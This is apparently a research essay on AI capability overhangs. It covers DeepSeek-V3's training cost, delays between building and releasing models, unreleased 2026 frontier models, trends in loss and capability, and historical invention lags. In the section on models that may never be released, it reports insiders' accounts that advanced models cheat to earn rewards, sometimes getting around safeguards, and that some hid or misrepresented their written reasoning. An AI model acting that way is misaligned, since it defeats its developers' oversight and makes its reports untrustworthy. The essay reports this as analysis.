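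V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them, the *active* parameters, do any work on a given token. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With N as the active parameters, C = 6ND gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's engineers give a slightly higher total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 250 billion FLOP per token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The difference is probably because the formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones.

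The reported chip-hours are enough for a run of that size. Pretraining took 2.664 million of them, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. On the day V3 came out, Willison pointed out that Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours, eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, on a similar amount of text. By the same formula, Meta's run also took eleven times as many FLOP, so its chips averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. The two companies got nearly the same work out of each chip-hour, and V3 was cheaper because it needed less arithmetic.

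### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that the pretraining experiments took two to four times as much compute as the run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at the same rental price. DeepSeek also had to pay its staff, and the technical report lists 139 technical authors. Interconnects guesses that running the company for a year cost closer to $500 million.

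*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives higher estimates. It puts DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them, and estimates that the company has access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, or about 4% of that total. The spending and the total number of chips are outsiders' estimates, and DeepSeek shares the chips with its parent company, which also uses them for trading.

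It is still fair to compare the $5.6 million with the cost of another company's final training run, but many people compared it with the billions that American companies spend in total.

### Three ways to save

The largest saving came from a design called *mixture of experts*. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, in which a token draws on earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that one network with many, called experts, and adds a small gate that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is:

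y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁(x) is the first expert's output, and G₁(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. Most of the weights are zero, so the computer skips the experts that have them. V3 sends each token to eight experts that the gate chooses and one that handles every token.

The idea dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google applied it to language models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (January 2017). One of their LSTMs had 4.3 billion parameters, most of them in its experts, and slightly beat the best published model after the same number of passes through the text, using 6% of the computation. But the method was awkward to use. The gate tended to send tokens to a few experts, which then learned faster and received even more, so the team had to add a penalty for uneven use. The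 experts also sat on different chips, and data moved between chips much more slowly than the chips could process it, so each expert had to do a lot of arithmetic on the data it received to keep the system efficient.

In January 2024, *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) refined the mixture of experts by splitting each expert into several smaller ones. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from 64 allows 4.4 billion, with the same amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek also had some experts process every token, so that the others need not all learn the same common knowledge. Its 16-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, with about 40% of the computation. In a small test, an earlier Google mixture of experts needed about 1.5 times as much computation to match DeepSeek's design,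 so much of the saving came from methods Google had published years before.

The second technique, *multi-head latent attention*, reduces the memory that attention uses. DeepSeek introduced it with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. While a model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. Llama 3.1-405B stores 516 kilobytes per token, or about 52 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. V3 stores a compressed version that takes only 70 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes for the same conversation. The model learns during training how to compress the numbers while losing little useful information. The technique mainly makes the model cheaper to run, so it does more to explain V3's low prices than to explain its low training cost.

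DeepSeek also did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so rounding errors are larger and big numbers can go out of range. In September 2022, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, a paper by Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, proposed two 8-bit formats. One can represent numbers up to 57,344, while the other is more precise but only goes up to 448. Software multiplies each block of numbers by a scaling factor so that they fit. Three-quarters of the way through simulated 8-bit training, a model of GPT-3's size had almost the same prediction error as the same model trained in 16-bit arithmetic. In October 2023, *FP8-LM* introduced a framework for training language models in 8-bit arithmetic.

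Eight-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones and can at best double a chip's speed. DeepSeek used them for only some of the work, and its chips did little more per hour than Meta's did in 16-bit. Most of the gain seems to have been lost to the extra traffic between experts and to the H800's links to other chips, which are slower than those of the H100s Meta used.

### When somebody could first have built it

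All three techniques were public by May 2024. Pretraining V3 took 54 days, so another company that started immediately could have finished in July, five months before V3 came out. This estimate allows no time for experiments, and DeepSeek's engineers had a head start because they had invented two of the refinements.

A version without the compressed attention memory could have been trained from January 2024, when the other pieces were in place. It would have cost more to run but not much more to train. A version that also used the older kind of experts could have been trained from early 2023, when large buyers were getting the first Hopper chips, which have fast 8-bit arithmetic. If that version needed 1.5 times the computation, training it would have cost about $8 million.

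V3's training text included answers from OpenAI's models, which were scarce online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. DeepSeek also used an early reasoning model to write training examples for V3. A 2023 version would probably have been weaker because it lacked both. The overhang was at least a few months and less than two years, and a few months is easier to defend for a model as good as V3.

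### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Investors reacted a month late, on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day. According to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, the fall erased $589 billion of the company's value, the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history and more than twice the previous record. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in the chip designer Broadcom fell over 19% and those in TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell over 15%.

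V3's cost had been public for 32 days by then. On the first day, Willison had written that a frontier-class model now seemed possible for under $6 million. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that V3's architecture gained wide attention only after R1 came out. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei suggests that R1 succeeded with the public partly because users could read its reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's.

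Investors presumably feared that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the drop in Nvidia's share price "baffling", arguing that companies spend any savings on training better models. Patel and colleagues also reported that demand for DeepSeek's models was already affecting the price of renting Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

### On the curve or ahead of it

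Amodei also argued that V3 was not a leap. He estimated that better methods and hardware cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance to about a quarter each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before V3, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, a difference he estimated was worth a factor of two in training cost. Together, these factors made it "totally normal" for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so he concluded that V3 was on the trend at best.

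Amodei's arithmetic is a little generous, because he counted from Sonnet's training to January 2025, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. On the trend, the cost would fall 2.2- to 3.2-fold in that time, or 4.5- to 6.3-fold for a model as far behind Sonnet as Amodei judged V3 to be. At $5.6 million, V3 was on the trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $36 million. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was three to six months early.

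The table repeats the calculation with other rates of progress, assuming Sonnet cost $30 million. The figures from MIRI and from Ho and colleagues are for compute, so they only approximate falls in price.

| Yearly fall in cost for equal performance | Source of the rate | Expected cost of a model like V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2020 paper by Amodei's team at OpenAI | $10–11 million |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | $6–8 million |
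| 4-fold | Amodei | $5–7 million |
| 16-fold | MIRI, lower estimate | $1.5–3 million |

V3 is a clear surprise only at the slowest rate, which Amodei considers out of date. But Amodei's own rate, compounded over seven years, would mean a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, its efficiency might drop from 60% to 40% because they are harder to coordinate. When its engineers restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold improvement, although efficiency is only back where it started. The company might also credit its programmers with a saving that came from a new chip. This second mistake matters less here, because Amodei is comparing costs in dollars, which include savings from both hardware and software.

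The factor of two is also open to dispute. V3 matched or beat GPT-4o and Sonnet on several published tests, though Amodei says Sonnet was much better at real programming. If V3 was as good as a $30 million Sonnet, it came five to eight months ahead of a fourfold trend. Amodei has a stake in the answer because he runs a competitor and argued in the same essay for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

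Outsiders could not have made this comparison in December 2024, because Anthropic and OpenAI had not published what their models cost. The best-documented rival was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Compared with Llama, V3 was an elevenfold saving in five months, while Amodei's trend predicts less than twofold. Much of this apparent leap came from comparing V3 with an unusually wasteful model. Llama used every parameter to process every token, years after Google had shown how to avoid that.

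### Why DeepSeek was first

American limits on chip exports are the most popular explanation. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 rules. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software to make up for the slower links, and arranged the work so the chips process one batch of text while exchanging data for another.

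The slow links can't explain the biggest saving, though, because a mixture of experts needs more traffic between chips than an ordinary model does. The number of chips explains it better. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3, a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B would have taken about 21 months. Meta had a cluster of over 16,000 chips, so it had less need to save computation. Amodei denies that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's savings, arguing that its whole fleet was within a factor of two or three of the size of those of the major American AI companies. DeepSeek could still have been short of chips for V3, since many of its chips may have been in other places or in use for other work. A small American company would have had the same reason to economize.

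DeepSeek also had an unusual owner. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading, bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the export rules, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer paid for it alone because outside investors saw no business model. They think this let DeepSeek act on new ideas faster than a bureaucracy like Google's. DeepSeek recruited only in China, valued ability over credentials, and reportedly offered some candidates over $1.3 million a year. It advertised jobs with unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips.

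American laboratories could have done all of that, and some may have been just as efficient without telling anyone. Patel and colleagues write that leading US laboratories had been training in 8-bit "for some time". They also point out that a month before R1, Google released a reasoning model that was cheaper to use and scored higher on the three tests Google reported, but it attracted little attention. Interconnects estimates that three to five other laboratories had done this kind of engineering well.

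The compressed attention memory does seem to have been new to the American companies, since Patel and colleagues report that it attracted their interest. So DeepSeek had a small technical lead in one area, but mostly it was the first to publish its methods along with what they cost. Secrecy therefore explains more of the surprise than any failure to use known methods. Meta is the exception, because it didn't adopt the known mixture-of-experts design until its next major model, Llama 4.

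### The falling cost of catching up

With V3, DeepSeek was catching up with existing models, which is easier than surpassing them. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is reachable and can train on a leading model's answers. MIRI estimated in December 2025 that the compute needed to catch up falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

The analysis combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, from 5 points upwards, the author listed each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement was 57-fold.

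The rates for individual scores varied from twofold to 30,000-fold. At low scores, the starting point is also wrong. GPT-4 scores 21.5 points, but the data contain so few weaker models that it counts as the first to reach 5. A much smaller model had almost certainly reached 5 earlier, so starting from GPT-4's compute exaggerates the later reduction in compute.

A commenter objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. The commenter argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next company to match them was bound to look impressive. The author removed both models and recalculated. The median stayed at 16, and the average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter accepted that the objection had been wrong, but still distrusted a method whose results vary so widely.

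By then the author's and the commenter's estimates were not far apart. The author's overall estimate was a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200, and the commenter's forecast for the same target implied about 13-fold. Both thought part of the measured gain might come from developers increasingly training for the benchmarks. The method also leaves out the computation that reasoning models use for each answer. V3 was not a reasoning model, so the slower rates in the table are a better guide to how surprising it was.

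One pair of models can be compared without the effects of reasoning training. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B in April 2025, seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, and Alibaba trained it with roughly a tenth of the compute it used for the older one. The two scored about the same even before any training in reasoning.

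Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, kept improving after that. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 15% more than V3. It scored 65.9 on the index, three times GPT-4's score, and was the first model with a reasonably reliable compute estimate to pass 65. People could also run such models without a data centre. Zhao and colleagues mention a server costing about $10,000 that runs the complete V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second.

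American companies used the same ideas. Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight family from April 2026, includes a mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters, according to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. Gemma 4 also saves attention memory in a different way, by reusing one layer's keys and values in other layers.

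## Models finished before the public saw them, from ChatGPT to 2026

Much of the surprise at DeepSeek's V3 came from other companies' secrecy about their costs and methods. Companies also keep finished models to themselves, sometimes for a year or more. Steady progress can look like a leap when outsiders have to wait for access to a working model, for facts about how its makers built it, or for somebody to discover what it can do.

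### ChatGPT and the chatbots that stayed inside

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model, part of the GPT-3.5 family, in early 2022 and was already selling developers access to similar models. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added further training on conversations and a free web page where anyone could use the model.

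A developer could have built a chat page on the models that OpenAI sold, though without ChatGPT's conversational training. Offering it for free would have been expensive. From September 2022 OpenAI charged 2 cents per thousand tokens for its best text model, so giving a million people one 1,000-token conversation each day would have cost $20,000 a day. Before September the price was three times as high.

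Google and Anthropic had working chatbots too. The table shows how long four models waited.

| Model | Working by | Open to the public | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard | 22 months |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | early 2022 | November 2022, as ChatGPT | 8–11 months |
| Claude (Anthropic) | spring 2022 | March 2023 | 10–12 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |

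The 22 months overstate Google's delay a little, because Bard ran on a later and smaller version of LaMDA, and Google had let some people try limited demonstrations from August 2022. CNBC reported that Google's managers defended their caution at a staff meeting that December, arguing that a chatbot's false answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot might replace those searches. Anthropic gave a different reason in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from March 2023. It had chosen to use the first Claude for safety research rather than release it, and began offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

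The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Rivals had needed most of a year to match GPT-3 because they first had to train a model of that size. Google already had the model, and ChatGPT's success gave it a stronger incentive to release one. ChatGPT is therefore one of the clearest cases of a realised overhang, although the overhang lasted less than a year.

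### Models that may never be released

By 2026 companies were more worried about what their models could do. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems, but did not offer it to the general public. In November, Madison Mills of Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

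The sources gave two technical reasons. First, as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. These accounts are anonymous, and Mills doesn't give the measurements behind them, but both companies' replies are consistent with longer delays before release. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

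Six days later Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic already had unreleased models. A chart it published on 4 December includes three, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that none of them was public. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The August model had gone unreleased for at least three months, but it may be an intermediate version that Anthropic never meant to sell, in which case "release lag" is the wrong description.

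People outside AI companies can still see some of the results of unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A forecaster who followed only released models could not have known when that ability arrived.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

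Outsiders can also use a model for months without knowing how much computation went into training it. On 4 December, Anthropic partly disclosed this for its Claude models in an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws. The article said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable anywhere at the time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. "In many cases they used considerably less," it added, as quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread.

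That is still a large training run, with about 30 times the computation of DeepSeek-V3, and it would cost about $170 million at V3's cost per operation. But outsiders had expected more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, had put the first training run of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, anybody who used that threefold overestimate to predict when a smaller company could train such a model would have put the date about nine months too late.

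Nesov also pointed out that because Anthropic wrote "most," its statement would be true even if its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used far more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks they probably did, perhaps along with Opus 5.5. The disclosure therefore mainly changes what we know about Anthropic's mid-range models.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that publishing the figure would help competitors, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November. Anthropic explained that this information "could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic was right, its competitors had an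 overhang that they could not see, because they lacked ideas that Anthropic already had.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement in loss

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who in November had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki hoped that companies would use the measure to agree common limits on development. For a text of n tokens, the loss is:

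L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later said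 the loss was falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the trend.

The contrast is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Models became much more capable in that time, but through later stages of training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had similar losses, yet they scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on that index, so at their pace the 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

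Measurement problems may explain some of the pattern. OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and a loss not corrected for this would understate progress in 2024. That could make the early line too flat, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later.

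#### Why capability did not jump as well

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models may differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Both skills raise benchmark scores, and OpenAI's models have combined them in different proportions over time. From 2024 to 2025, better use of long reasoning could have raised the scores while loss barely moved. In 2026 faster improvement in prediction could have become the main source of gains without changing the overall pace. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. It fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, but METR has not yet proposed an independent measure of how well models use long reasoning that would let anyone test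 it.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw gives a more ordinary explanation for the fall in loss and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied that research in several larger runs over the next five or six months, using computers it already had. By this account, the fall in loss was a realised overhang.

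By a rough calculation, gw's account requires OpenAI's research to have progressed at about twice the pace its loss figures showed, rather than seven times. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117. Spread over those nine months and the two stalled years before them, that is 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier average. Two years of delayed work at the earlier average would not be enough, because 0.117 equals more than five years of progress at that rate, but that average includes the years when pretraining was failing.

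Anthropic's figures also support gw. Its loss fell faster in 2026 too, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, and METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. We would expect that difference if OpenAI was making up for a stall. The two companies used different test texts, so we can't compare how far their losses fell. Since Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up at least a little without a comparable stall, some of the improvement was probably new. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient.

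### Eight months of progress in two

Mythos Preview arrived 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic compared the two on its own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, puts their scores at about 153 and 161, as read from Anthropic's chart. Anthropic also fitted a trend line whose slope could change at Opus 4.6. The line rose 15.7 points a year before that model and 67.4 afterwards, or 4.28 times as fast. Two months at the new rate equal 8.6 months at the old one.

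The headline number is less reliable than it looks. At 67.4 points a year, the gain over 61 days would be 11 points, but the gain read from the chart is only 8, or about six months of progress at the earlier pace. The choice of turning point matters even more. When Anthropic placed the change one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the pace less than doubled. The result also depends on the announcement date, which was partly Anthropic's choice. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, those 8 points would have taken four months, and progress would have looked only one and a half times as fast as before.

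In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, considers several explanations for the jump. The two he finds most plausible are that it was a fluke or Anthropic was catching up, and that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model.

#### A larger model

Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, so Todd thinks it was about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic had trained it with about 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right and Opus 4.6 used less than 10²⁶, as Nesov thinks likely, Anthropic raised training compute more than tenfold in one step. At the ordinary growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, that increase would take over a year and a half. Greenblatt's guess may be too high, since outsiders have tended to overestimate Anthropic's training runs. Nesov uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a working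 figure for the later Fable 5.0, and if Mythos Preview used a similar amount, the increase was still at least threefold.

Opus 4.7 is the best evidence for this explanation. Anthropic announced it only nine days after Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 scored on the old trend line. A general improvement in Anthropic's methods should have helped both models, although Anthropic may have settled the design of Opus 4.7 before the newest methods were ready.

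#### Catching up with OpenAI

When an outside analyst converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, Mythos Preview scored close to the trend for the whole industry. A model can be a leap over its maker's earlier models and still fall on the industry trend if the maker had been behind. The conversion was rough, and it gave at least one older model the wrong score.

A comment from late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread, extends this argument to the rest of Anthropic's recent progress. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, by a similar factor, the commenter suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year late. The general idea had been public since o1, so this would be an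 overhang of about a year at one company. This account explains a faster trend in scores better than it explains a single model that scores above the trend.

#### Help from AI

If AI had caused the jump by speeding up Anthropic's own research, the jump would not be a realised overhang, because the AI's research labour would be a new input. Anthropic denied that this had happened. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret and conceded that this was the evidence it was least able to support in public.

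A simple model makes the denial credible. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Anthropic's researchers reported that Opus 4.6, the best model they had while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview, made them twice as productive at the median. If software progress on the same computers scales with productivity to the power of 0.55, that would have made progress about 46% faster. To make six months of progress in two, they would have needed to be more than seven times as productive. People also tend to overestimate such gains, and METR found that software engineers did so by a wide margin.

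The question is more open for the months after April, when Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR also concluded that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computers for experiments. Counting those computers reduces AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to under half.

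dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that one jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits Anthropic's scores well. That combination seems the most plausible reading. A larger model explains most of the jump, and some mixture of AI assistance, extra computers and delayed reinforcement learning explains the faster progress around it. The public data can't separate the three. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", whereas Anthropic's stock-market filing says only that it "may imminently meet" it. Anthropic has since proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computers between uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development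 inside frontier labs*. Such figures would help to settle the argument.

### Old ciphers and new models

Some model abilities go unnoticed even after release. In autumn 2026 people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, some centuries old. AFP reported in "'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers" (October 2026) that an engineer, Carter Church, had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the agency that AI users had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

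The solutions came almost immediately after GPT-6 Astra's release in mid-September, which suggests that most of the ability was new. If older models had been equally good, the rush could have started at any time in the previous year or two, since the list was public. Anyone could have pasted a cipher into a chatbot, and some hobbyist probably did. But one widely reported success can send many people back to a problem they had given up on, so a burst of attention could also have produced a cluster of solutions.

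A weak model could also have been useful for ciphers, because a person can recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. If the text is long enough, a wrong key almost never produces readable French. An older model that succeeded only once in a few hundred attempts could therefore have solved one. At six hours per attempt, 256 attempts would take 64 days, or less with several copies running at once. Hardly anyone would have used that much computing time on an old letter without some sign that it might work.

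Unlike most claims about overhangs, this one is easy to test by giving the same ciphers to models from 2025 with internet access switched off. Those models finished training before anyone published the solutions, so they could not have memorised them. If they solved a third of the list in a few hundred attempts each, the ciphers would count as a partial overhang of a year or more. Until somebody runs that test, the better guess is that the ability is new.

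### How much ability still lies unused

In *The Overhang* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, argues that people barely use existing models' abilities and often don't understand them. He asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for a forthcoming book, without giving clear instructions. It built an animated scene in Blender, a professional 3D program that he hadn't known it could operate, then added a script, voices and music. The film took 45 minutes. In another project, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, and placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots.

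Mollick estimates that such projects would have taken people weeks. They are good evidence that even an expert user can't list what a model can do. They are weaker evidence of how long abilities go unused, because both models were new when Mollick tried them. Mollick also chose the projects, noticed errors and asked for better versions, so the results depended on skills that many users lack.

Supporters of the "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis go further, believing that today's models could already do much harder work if people divided and assigned it better. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, seems to support them, since Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. But gw infers from OpenAI's charts that the agents ran on GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased related model, which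 would mean that OpenAI used a better model as well as better organisation.

Where researchers can separate the effects of training from those of how a model is used, training has usually mattered more. On competition maths, voting among many of GPT-4o's answers gained only a small fraction of what OpenAI gained by training o1 to reason. No user could have got GPT-4o to perform like o3, even though the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. In programming, elaborate surrounding software also added little to Claude 4 Opus's score. Long projects with many agents may be different, because users have had less time to learn how to organise them. A fair test would compare old and new ways of organising agents that run on the same model.

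Cost explains some of the gap. In one research run at Anthropic, an unreleased model wrote 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, which would cost roughly $1,250 at the highest current list prices. Parekh (2026) calculates in the newsletter article *AI* that a subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in that time. A university department could easily pay $1,250 for one attempt at a problem it cared about, but few people would spend that much to find out whether a model can do something nobody has seen it do.

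## How long past inventions waited

Long before AI, useful inventions went unbuilt, unsold or unused for decades. These delays fall at different stages, though writers often quote them as if they were all alike. An invention may be feasible for years before anyone makes it, then take years more to go on sale and decades to spread. Only the delay before invention matches the case of a feasible AI model that nobody has built. The delay before the first sale resembles the lag between building a model and releasing it, and slow spread resembles the gap between what AI tools can do and what most customers do with them.

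Most of the data concern the two later stages, because feasible dates are so hard to establish.

### From invention to first sale

*Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) traced nine processes for cracking petroleum, which means splitting heavy oil molecules into lighter ones that can serve as gasoline. For each process, Enos picked the one or two inventions in which its main idea first appeared, then counted the years until the first commercial plant. The intervals ran from 3 to 24 years, with a median of 11.

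Enos also collected 35 products from other industries, from the spinning jenny to the ball-point pen. They took a median of 8 years to reach the market. The average was 13.6 years, pulled up by three very slow products: the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyrocompass (56) and the mechanical cotton picker (53).

These figures are longer than a release lag would be, because for the 35 products Enos counted from the first conception of something close to the commercial form, whether or not it worked yet. The chatbots of 2021 and 2022 were already working when their wait of 7 to 22 months began. Enos's sample also includes only products that somebody eventually sold, and he calls his choice of starting dates "quite arbitrary".

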